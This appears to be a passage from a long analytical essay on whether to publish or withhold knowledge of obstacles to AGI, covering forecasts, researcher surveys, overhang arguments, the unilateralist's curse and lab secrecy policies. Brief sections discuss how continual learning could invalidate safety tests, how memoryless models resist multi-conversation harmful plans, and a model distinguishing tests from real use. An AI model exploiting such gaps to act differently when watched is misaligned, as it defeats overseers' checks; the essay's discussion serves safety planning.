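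The list would be more useful to a smaller developer without such records, or if it included something the agents would keep missing. A model that learns about AI from published papers tends to pick up the field's mistakes. In 2021, a model would have learned that Kaplan scaling was the right way to divide a computing budget, and might have left the error off its list for the same reason people did. Agents that rerun basic experiments could find such an error without anyone pointing it out, but they would need enough computing power and a reason to doubt the accepted answer.

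## What silence costs: forecasts, surveys and researchers' accounts

When outsiders keep quiet about the obstacles to AGI, a leading laboratory that can find them itself loses little. Forecasters, governments and independent safety researchers lose more, because they have no internal test results to study and depend on what people who understand AI are willing to tell them.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

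In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an essay that called short AI timelines a scam. She argued that incentives pushed people to say AGI was near, whether or not they knew they were exaggerating. She had also met people who wanted to discuss AGI strategy only in private, so that rivals wouldn't get the wrong ideas. She thought they had little evidence for this fear. If the reasons for a short timeline are secret, outsiders can't check it.

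A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that sharing the reasons could be dangerous. Someone might expect AGI soon because two existing technologies would work well together, and announcing this could prompt a developer to combine them. The employee conceded that silence had a drawback, because others might already have tried the combination and found that it didn't work. This example is closer to a fix than to an obstacle, since it tells a developer what to build.

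Another reader proposed that people publish their forecasts as probabilities and say how much rests on reasons they won't share. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 30% on public evidence and 60% with private evidence included. The private evidence multiplies the odds by 3.5, from 3:7 to 3:2. A reader who starts at 10% and fully trusts the forecaster can apply the same factor and reach 28%. But if a second forecaster reports the same shift, the reader can't tell whether it comes from new evidence or the same secret. If it's the same secret, applying the factor again would mistakenly take the reader to 58%.

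The same reader thought that a lack of good public discussion would cause other problems. Safety researchers would be wrong more often because nobody had criticised their reasoning, and they would waste effort working out each other's arguments from scratch. People would find it harder to coordinate, and other AI researchers would take the safety field less seriously. The reader added that sharing the reasoning behind AI forecasts is less risky because the forecasts are usually wrong, and a mistaken idea gives a developer little help.

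Silence can also skew public debate. One participant imagined someone who worries about biological weapons and reads an article claiming that they are very hard to use. Correcting the article would mean explaining how to use them, so the person leaves the mistake uncorrected. In 2019 the people keeping quiet had private reasons to expect AGI soon, which would have made the public debate look too sceptical. Conjecture asks for silence from people who know of reasons why AGI might take longer, which has the opposite effect.

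Defenders of secrecy pointed out that someone who can't reveal a danger often can't explain why it is dangerous either, and that punishing them for this is unfair. A critic answered that the person could tell someone both sides trust, who could then vouch for them. That might work for a single technical secret, but it is harder to see who could vouch for a forecast to governments and the public.

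Six years later, one participant in the discussion wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that AI's promoters had been right in 2019 to call it underrated, even though some argued badly. Taylor's complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on who was right about the dates, because readers in 2019 could have judged even a correct forecast of rapid progress better if they had been able to examine the reasons for it.

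### Whether insiders forecast better because they knew more

If secrecy makes outsiders' forecasts worse, insiders should forecast better. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found a pattern like this. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

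| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

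Private knowledge is one explanation for the leaders' success, since they see unreleased models months before anyone else and know what their researchers plan to try next. But Todd traced his own early errors to misreading public information. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that, on the scale where progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved without access to company secrets.

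Other outsiders also forecast well. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey about 2025 in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters underestimated results on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points, and on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, by about 13.

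Company leaders also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look well informed whenever progress is rapid, and one 18-month period is too short to show whether they have inside knowledge. Insiders' hints can also be unreliable. Transformer reported that Anthropic's confidence about continual learning in 2025 led some people online to wonder whether its researchers knew something others didn't. No satisfying solution had appeared publicly by late November 2026.

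The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another such problem, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Early results from unreleased models might have corrected that belief sooner.

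A list of obstacles would probably have helped these forecasters less than test results would. Their usual error was to underestimate AI progress, and reading more about what AI couldn't do might have made it worse. They lacked a sense of how quickly developers overcome obstacles. A dated public list can provide this over time, because readers can later count how many of the obstacles remain. Patel publicly named continual learning as an obstacle and gave odds and a date, so readers can see exactly how much his forecast has changed since.

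### What researchers think is missing

Surveys can show whether researchers agree about the obstacles. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. The survey received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% were based mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Forecasters can learn very little about dates from this result, because someone who expects a single new method to produce AGI next year could give the same answer as someone who expects it to take fifty years of work.

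The respondents agreed less about what should be added. Slightly over 55% of them, or about 260 people, answered the optional questions on reasoning. They were asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, AI would need to reason as well as people. About 62% answered 50% or more, and about 38% answered 25% or less. It isn't clear what it would mean for half of an AI system to be symbolic, and the people who chose to answer may care more about the subject than others do. Language models have since solved open mathematics problems from a single prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of 50%.

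The 24 researchers on the report's panel were more specific. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, they wrote that current systems struggle with long-term planning, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world, cannot learn continually, and lack a human-like structured memory of events. This list was publicly available in March 2025, three months before Patel's essay.

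Larger surveys have asked mainly about dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The group's date for a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the next survey in the series, again found shorter expectations. A shift of 13 years in one year suggests that researchers' dates were never very firm, and that publishing them gives governments a better indication of current opinion than of when AGI will arrive.

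Interviews show more of the reasoning. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited (14%) in August and September 2025. They asked about AI that automates AI research, which is narrower than AGI. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas.

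Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what research to do, and many expected the second to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was recognising a good idea among many bad ones, since models can already generate ideas easily. Another worried that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise good ideas. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

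Company and university researchers may disagree partly because they have unequal information. Company researchers had seen earlier objections fail from the inside, and their leaders encouraged them to discuss where the technology was going. One participant said that people in universities who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", so fear of embarrassment can keep academics quiet even when nobody asks them to be. But believers in AGI also tend to join the companies, and some participants thought that companies dependent on investors had reason to exaggerate. The interviews covered few people, chosen partly through personal recommendations, so they are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

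Academics are now less confident about naming things AI can't do. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic who attended a meeting on AI safety that October writes that it is "very hard to find concrete tasks" that researchers are sure AI won't soon manage. This is one person's impression, and it concerns tasks, whereas Patel's complaint was about how models learn. Researchers may still know of missing methods even if they can't name a task that will stay out of reach.

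Field and colleagues also asked how companies would handle powerful research systems. In their summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use, but in their detailed results the figure was half of the 20 who answered clearly. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a system would help competitors. One participant called internal use "a big risk factor" because outsiders would have less information. Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reporting on how far companies had automated their research. Field and colleagues didn't ask whether researchers should keep quiet about obstacles, so this support doesn't show that participants would oppose Conjecture's request.

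### Preparing for models that keep learning

Knowing what AI lacks helps safety researchers see which of their methods depend on its limits. For example, a company that tests a model and freezes its weights before release can assume that its customers use the model it tested. That assumption fails with continual learning, because the weights change after release. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that machine-learning students learn to keep training and testing strictly separate. Models that train while in use don't keep them separate, so earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore", as the publication Transformer quotes her.

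Suppose a company updates a model every week, and each update has a 1% chance of undoing a safeguard that the original tests confirmed. If the updates are independent, there is a 41% chance that the safeguard will have failed by the end of a year. The company could rerun its tests after every update, but that is much harder if each customer's copy learns different things. Bing Liu, who wrote the continual-learning textbook, added that a model with several learning systems running in parallel could be very hard to control, because people might not know which part had made a mistake.

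Safety researchers who know continual learning is coming can develop quick tests to run after each update, ways to restore an earlier version, and limits on who can teach the model. If these take 18 months to build and continual learning arrives in 12, researchers who start now will finish six months after it arrives, while those who first hear of it on release day will finish 18 months after.

Researchers can begin this work once the obstacle is named, but they would need more detail to finish it. In a design like Google's Titans, where only a small memory network changes, they could clear the memory and compare the model's behaviour before and after. If all the weights change, they need saved copies of the whole model. The details that would help them most are therefore those closest to a fix, which are also riskier to publish.

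Some current safeguards may also depend unintentionally on an obstacle to AGI. For example, a model that keeps no memory between conversations can't easily carry out a harmful plan across many of them. Anyone relying on that weakness for safety needs to know that developers are trying to remove it.

### Researchers outside the laboratories

In early 2023 Roman Leventov, an independent safety researcher, asked whether private AGI research had already made work like his ineffective. OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its work, and MIRI had kept its research private by default for more than four years. Leventov thought the work that independent researchers could safely do without access to private knowledge was mostly ineffective.

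Leventov suggested that a group of laboratories create a shared private research space. Outsiders would sign non-disclosure and non-compete agreements, and in return would learn what the laboratories knew without becoming employees. He acknowledged that few academics would join, because they want to publish, and that the help from those who did might not justify the extra risk of leaks.

Leventov's account is direct evidence that one researcher felt hindered by silence, but he gave no example of a project that failed because of missing information. Another person who had earlier proposed a similar scheme asked researchers about it and found that it didn't seem to solve a problem any of them had. Leventov replied that the problem was in how the whole field was organised, and that individual researchers might not notice it. He also wanted knowledge that went well beyond obstacles, such as what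 unreleased models can do. Reading that models cannot learn on the job doesn't provide that information.

Daniel Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones on the way to AGI would make rivals race harder. By April 2025, when he published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he expected rivals to race about as hard as they could anyway, and the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing. He noted that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. By AGI he means a system that matches the best people at every cognitive task, which is a stricter definition than usual.

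Kokotajlo wanted companies to release their most important internal measurements, let employees describe how they use unreleased models, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models for safety work. One critic accepted that China might learn the companies' secrets anyway, but thought American companies were much less able to spy on each other. Rival companies could use the disclosures to choose the right research and raise money, and could train their own models on the outputs of the models outsiders were using.

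A defender of openness replied that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, but that everyone else can dismiss it as hype without credible sources. If so, disclosure would tell the public much more than it would tell rivals. The critic still worried that a disclosure rule binding every company would pass information from careful companies to reckless ones. Neither offered a measurement of how much rivals would gain.

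That objection is much weaker against a public list of obstacles. Rivals can't copy a model's outputs from a statement that the model doesn't learn on the job. A list also helps safety researchers less, because they still can't examine the model.

People inside the companies can also warn the public without naming any obstacle. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which told the public that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help "establish common knowledge" that companies and countries might need to coordinate. Employees chose whether to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show what a typical employee thinks.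 The statement gives governments a reason to prepare soon, but safety researchers can't learn from it which of their tests will stop working.

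## How a decision to publish or withhold is weighed

Someone who has noticed an obstacle to AGI, and is unsure whether to write about it, can roughly estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive as a result:

expected acceleration = chance that the point is new to people who could use it × chance that they act on it × days saved if they do.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the essay's point is new to developers, a 10% chance that they then act on it, and that acting on it would bring AGI 90 days sooner. The expected acceleration is 0.45 days, or about 11 hours. That average combines a 199-in-200 chance that the essay changes nothing with a 1-in-200 chance that AGI arrives three months early.

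The days saved measure how much earlier AGI arrives, so they are zero if something else would delay AGI for longer. The formula leaves out any delay from discouraging investors, so the true figure could be negative.

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, but some inputs are much more uncertain than others. The table below varies one input at a time over an illustrative range and keeps the other two at the values above.

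| Input changed | Low value | Acceleration | High value | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the point is new | 0.1% | 13 minutes | 50% | 4.5 days |
| Chance that developers act on it | 1% | 1 hour | 50% | 2.3 days |
| Days saved if they do | 10 | 1 hour | 365 | 1.8 days |

The chance that the point is new affects the decision most. It is also the easiest input to check, since a search of published papers will often settle it. However, the inputs tend to be correlated. For example, a claim that contradicts what the whole field believes is more likely to be new, but developers are less likely to act on it.

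All three depend on how much is disclosed. For the bare statement that models don't learn on the job, plausible values might be 0.1%, 5% and 30 days, which multiply to about two minutes. For a fix that a leading laboratory has tested and kept private, they might be 50%, 50% and 180 days, which multiply to 45 days.

### Comparing the cost with the benefit

Publishing can also speed up safety research, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the point is new to safety researchers and a 10% chance that they act on it, and that acting on it saves them 30 days. Their work is then ready 0.6 days sooner on average, while AGI arrives 0.45 days sooner, so safety research gains 0.15 days relative to AGI. If the chance that the point is new to developers were 10% instead of 5%, safety research would lose 0.3 days.

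The result therefore depends heavily on whether the point is more likely to be new to safety researchers or to developers. The case for publishing is stronger for most items on public lists, because developers see their own models fail every day. It is weaker for a diagnosis from inside one company, which may be as new to rival companies as to safety researchers. Publishing also helps forecasters and governments, but that benefit is hard to express in days.

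In a discussion among alignment researchers about what to publish, one participant proposed a test that doesn't require predicting when AGI will arrive. Researchers would publish a result if it helped alignment more, relative to how much it advanced capabilities, than the average piece of AI research does. This standard is lenient because most AI research does little for alignment. Another participant pointed out that if the field as a whole is heading for failure, an average result brings failure closer.

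### Whether a lost day comes back

Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, argued that some of the time lost to acceleration may be regained, whereas the discussion so far has treated all of it as permanently lost. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), which was testing whether models could become dangerous and had to decide how much to publish. His estimates concern language-model agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in a series of steps.

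Companies were spending billions of dollars on making language models larger. Christiano reasoned that if they spent only millions on turning the models into agents, they would leave an overhang of easy improvements, and a small investment later could suddenly make AI much more capable. Working on agents earlier would leave fewer of these improvements for when more money arrived. He guessed that each day of progress gained this way would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

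He also guessed that a day in the future is worth about twice as much as a day now. Once AI systems are clearly risky, more people will work on the risks, they will have real failures to study in the laboratory, and governments will be more willing to act.

If speeding up progress by a day now gives back *c* days later, and each later day is worth *k* of today's, the net value of the acceleration is *ck* − 1, where the 1 is the day lost now.

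| Days given back (*c*) | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

At Christiano's figures, *c* = 0.5 and *k* = 2, the gain and the loss cancel. AGI still arrives half a day sooner, but more of the remaining time falls in the period when time is most useful. With *k* = 2, the net effect of the essay that brings AGI forward by 0.45 days ranges from a loss of 0.45 days at *c* = 0 to a gain of 0.36 days at *c* = 0.9.

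Christiano's footnotes limit how widely the estimate applies. Speeding up every part of AI by a day must bring AGI forward by exactly a day, so *c* averages zero across all kinds of progress. He expected *c* to be positive in areas that received little investment, negative in areas that received a lot, and well below zero for improvements in computing power. Agents were neglected in 2023, but companies now compete hard to build them, so by his reasoning *c* has probably fallen for agents. He also thought that by 2023 accelerating AI in general was harmful on average.

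### The dispute over overhangs

Richard Ngo (2026) attacked this way of thinking in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, quoting Christiano's argument about agents as an example. Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, had come to believe that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance the technology they feared. He held that the most basic model of progress is that things take time, so doing them earlier lets people do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually speed up AI research, which implies that early advances compound.

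In Christiano's terms, compounding can make *c* negative, but it doesn't always. In the earlier example of a one-off 5% improvement, capability stayed 13 days ahead, so *c* was zero. For *c* to be negative, the early gain has to make later research faster than it would otherwise have been. A better chip design or an AI system that helps build its successor might do this.

Ngo also objects that people can use overhangs to excuse almost anything. An overhang argument only works if some limit will slow progress later. But safety-minded people have used such arguments to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and wider public understanding of what AI can do. If each of them assumes that some other input will be the limit, and every input has somebody speeding it up, no limit remains. Ngo calls this the "bottleneck of the gaps".

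The supply of computer chips was the most plausible limit. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would help prevent an overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have made that overhang larger. Investment in AI has since grown so much that it accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Many people in AI safety now also take seriously the idea that software alone could set off runaway progress, which a shortage of chips would not slow much.

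Christiano had already responded in 2023 to the claim that early progress builds momentum. He said that calculations on paper and the previous ten years of AI were both evidence against it, and that he hadn't seen anyone explain the momentum view in detail. Ngo's essay explains more of it, though without numbers. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, disagrees with much of the essay but accepted this part and called overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

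Zero is a sensible starting value for *c* because *c* averages zero across all kinds of progress. Anyone who uses a higher value should be able to name the limit that will slow progress later and explain why nobody will remove it. Nobody has done this for most obstacles to AGI.

### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano also had reasons for openness that don't depend on overhangs. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefit of sharing information about AI's capabilities is 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. Developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions. They may wrongly assume, for example, that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond largely to evidence of what AI can do. He thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

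He gave several reasons why publishing would do little harm. The people most eager to build larger models were already limited by money, computing power and a shortage of trained scientists, so making more people eager would have little effect. People who work with models every day have a good sense of their strengths and weaknesses, so published tests mostly inform outsiders. He also thought recent progress had come mainly from greater scale and efficiency, and had depended little on researchers knowing in detail what models could and couldn't do. If so, naming obstacles would not help developers much either.

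Christiano claimed that agents are an unusually safe kind of AI, picturing agents whose steps people can read and check. Habryka disagreed because he expected developers to train agents by trial and error on whole tasks, which would make them hard to inspect. The field has since moved in that direction with reasoning models. But Habryka still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, so Christiano's case for sharing it doesn't depend on agents being unusually safe.

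Christiano's estimate that the benefit is 5 to 10 times the harm probably doesn't hold for lists of obstacles. Much of that benefit comes from people learning that AI can do more than they thought, whereas from a list of obstacles they learn what it can't do. If such a list brought a tenth of the benefit and did the same harm, the benefit would be 0.5 to 1 times the harm, so publishing would do at least as much harm as good. But the harm is probably smaller too, because investors find a list of failings less exciting than a new ability.

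### Short timelines, and people who want AGI sooner

If AGI is only about a year away, a disclosure can save fewer days. Reducing the saving from 90 days to 30 cuts the expected acceleration from 0.45 days to 0.15. But each lost day matters more, and there is less time to regain it. Once a day now is worth as much as any later day, *k* falls to 1 and the net value of a day's acceleration is *c* − 1, which is negative whenever *c* is below 1. So even someone who accepts the overhang argument can't use it to justify a speed-up at the very end.

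Short timelines also reduce some of the benefits of publishing. A warning is of little use if safety researchers can't act on it before AGI arrives, though one that a government can act on within weeks is still useful. Short timelines make silence more practical too, because people can keep a secret for a month more easily than for ten years, as Conjecture pointed out in its policy on information hazards.

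Reaching AGI sooner could save lives, but it would also leave less time to prepare. Suppose AGI would prevent 10,000 deaths a day through better medicine. Bringing it forward by 0.45 days would then save 4,500 lives. Now suppose that an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of human extinction by two percentage points. Losing 0.45 days would then raise that chance by about one in 40,000, which is equivalent to 200,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The two effects would balance if an extra year lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.05 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower this break-even figure.

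Somebody who thinks preparation does less good than this should publish, starting with the points newest to developers, the same points a more worried person would withhold. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues list delay to AGI's benefits among the downsides of secrecy. They expect the delay to be small because they doubt that publication policies change AGI's arrival date very much.

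### The unilateralist's curse

These estimates can be wrong. If several people know about the same obstacle, it becomes public as soon as one of them decides to publish, so the person most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone. Bostrom and others called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper, which Wasil and colleagues draw on.

Suppose that publishing would be a mistake, and that ten people each have an independent 10% chance of publishing anyway. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes. With thirty people, that chance rises to 96%. The opposite mistake rarely has any effect, because something worth publishing stays hidden only if everyone wrongly withholds it. A group can therefore publish too much even if each member has good judgement.

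Each person could reduce this risk by demanding stronger evidence before publishing. To lower the group's chance of a mistake from 65% to about 10%, each of the ten would have to cut their own from 10% to about 1%. They could also vote and publish only when at least six of the ten are in favour, which would lower the chance of a mistake to about one in 6,800. Voting helps much less if they all read the same forum and overlook the same things as a result. If they always made the same mistake together, the chance would be 10% with or without a vote.

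Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, and have researchers answer a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing. They also suggest storing findings in private, time-stamped repositories, so that researchers can later prove they had an idea first and have less reason to rush to publish. But as one alignment researcher pointed out, reviews inside each organisation leave the decision with whichever organisation is least careful.

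The unilateralist's curse is the risk that one person will publish harmful information that others would withhold. If many people have noticed an obstacle to AGI, it will almost certainly become public, but developers will almost certainly have noticed it too, so the curse is less of a worry than it first appears. It matters most when a few people share private information, such as a laboratory's employees or the outsiders who test its models.

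Withholding information may also go against what most people in a field think best. Christiano agreed that small groups shouldn't defy the consensus about a risk, but he believed that most AI safety researchers favoured sharing information about capabilities. He saw no safe default, because keeping the public ignorant could also end in catastrophe. Wasil and colleagues do distinguish between withholding and publishing, because a researcher can publish a secret later but can't take back a publication. Even so, a warning loses much of its value if it comes after a government has made its decision.

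### The rules organisations use

Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels: secret, private and public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Employees could discuss a private project with named groups, such as another alignment organisation, and anyone could hear about a public one. A project that might conceivably advance capabilities was secret by default. Leahy, the chief executive, acted as "infohazard coordinator" and had access to everything. Anyone who leaked a secret on purpose would lose their job. Staff who were asked directly were supposed to admit that they were following a secrecy policy.

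Conjecture would publish a private project only if every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. It was considering Christiano and Yudkowsky as outsiders. The rule works against the unilateralist's curse, because one optimist can't publish alone. It is also slow, and Conjecture knew that secrecy had drawbacks. It wrote in its policy that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and that their whole value comes from sharing them.

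MIRI went further and kept its research private by default, because it worried about advancing capabilities. Ngo praises this as a real sacrifice, since researchers who don't publish give up attention and money. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI was right to be so cautious without knowing the research it withheld.

Anthropic does not treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It has said that it weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and holds a formal review in difficult cases. According to Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. They add that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested in an interview with *Time* that the industry's culture of open publication might have to end.

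A case-by-case review that starts out weighing safety against acceleration may end up protecting a company's commercial lead. Marks, the Anthropic researcher, wrote in reply to Ngo that he now publishes less, because some of his work is too routine to interest anyone and some involves confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some would also make models more commercially valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or who worry about helping competitors.

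A law against publishing advances in algorithms would be stricter than any of these policies. It would cover fixes and perhaps some diagnoses, but a statement that AI is bad at something would hardly count as an advance. Leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, so the law would mainly affect universities and companies that release open models.

### Judging each case

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues against blanket rules. When someone suggested that people worried about AI risk should stop considering whether their work shortens timelines, Byrnes replied that some actions shorten timelines very slightly and bring a large safety benefit, while others shorten them a great deal for almost no benefit, and that nobody can tell the two apart without examining each case. He would therefore also reject Leake's view that nearly everything should stay private.

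Byrnes often withholds an idea when he thinks that, if true, it would matter a lot and anyone building AGI would be bound to discover it. He may keep thinking about it in private, and he discusses it openly once somebody else has published it. He loses little by waiting, because he expects the idea to come out anyway. For the same reason, withholding it only delays it until somebody else finds it, which took a matter of weeks for chain-of-thought prompting and may take years for a less obvious idea. Byrnes finds these decisions stressful and never learns whether he got them right, but he still thinks deciding case by case is far better than following a fixed policy.

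The main weakness of judging each case is that people reach the answer they want. Ngo thinks estimates of what would have happened otherwise are especially easy to bias because so many stories are plausible. One commenter on his essay described "a kind of accounting fraud" in which people count only the good effects of their actions as making a difference. Someone who wants to publish an obstacle might tell themselves that every developer already knows about it but that safety researchers, who read the same papers, don't. Writing down both probabilities before multiplying makes the inconsistency easier to notice.

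Ngo suggests that people choose as if they were deciding for many others in a similar position, say publicly which beliefs their decision depends on, and admit it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. For example, someone publishing an essay about an obstacle to AGI could predict that the essay won't change developers' plans, and check a year later.

Withholding ideas can also hurt the researchers who do it. At a retreat in early 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to write out intermediate reasoning, why they would be weak agents, and what might help. The group published none of it. Kulveit says people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and that the group had trouble raising money and keeping staff in the following years. Withholding the ideas probably delayed developers very little, since Google researchers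 had published chain-of-thought prompting a year earlier.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

AI companies recently had to decide how much to publish about something much more dangerous than an essay. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

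The companies disclosed the problem but withheld its cause and the means of attack. The disclosure was useful because defenders can protect themselves without knowing the details, by switching to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. But attackers now know from the announcement that there is something to find, much as the French neutron paper encouraged other governments in 1939. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a British official, Ollie Whitehouse, who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat.

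Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals nothing to exploit.

The government wanted more than discretion, and VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US National Security Agency had been trying to slow the work down. The article compared the effort to a "secret regulatory regime". The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. People who favour naming obstacles to AGI make the same argument.

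The comparison with cryptography is only partly helpful for obstacles to AGI. Defenders can act on a warning about a cryptographic flaw, and the details become less dangerous once they have switched to the new standards. There is no similar point at which the details of an obstacle to AGI become less dangerous, except perhaps when somebody overcomes it. The people most likely to act on a public description of an obstacle are also the developers whom the author hopes to slow down.

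### Between publishing and silence

An author can also publish part of what they know, or tell only some people. In 2023, ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts, the details of the agents it had tested and most of its observations about their strengths and weaknesses. Beth Barnes also posted a document on the group's behalf about the risks of publishing and how the group had responded to them. Christiano thought the group should eventually share considerably more.

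One reader worried that companies would compete for the best score on such tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task without naming the model that achieved it. ARC Evals had already done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. The public could see roughly what AI could do, while companies learned less about how they compared.

For its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave each company a private report. The companies decided which of their confidential evidence METR could make public, but had no editorial control over the public report. A similar arrangement could work for obstacles to AGI. An evaluator could discuss a weakness in detail with the company and its safety researchers, and tell the public only that the weakness exists and which safety measures depend on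 it. This would limit how much rivals learn, but the company could still use the details to advance its own models.

Authors can also delay publication. In the earlier example, publishing gave safety research a net gain of 0.15 days relative to AGI. Suppose that waiting three months halved the chance that the point was still new to developers and reduced the safety benefit by a sixth. The net gain would rise to about 0.28 days. If AGI were so close that waiting halved the safety benefit, the net gain would be less than 0.1 days, and publishing immediately would be better.

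Another option is to publish quietly, without a striking title or publicity. Few people read an obscure paper, but this offers less protection now that AI systems can search everything online. It may still keep an obstacle from becoming a popular research topic, which matters if the main danger is an attention hazard.

Someone who wants to help forecasters without helping developers can give a time estimate without details, as one of Conjecture's readers did, and let others check the reasons later. A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested posting a hash of an idea, a short code computed from the text. The code doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can confirm that it matches. An author could publish a forecast with a hash of the reasons, then release the reasons once somebody has overcome the obstacle. Another commenter had considered doing this for his own ideas about capabilities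 but decided against it. To prove that an idea was good, he would have had to write it up in detail and perhaps run experiments, which was too much work for something he didn't intend to use.
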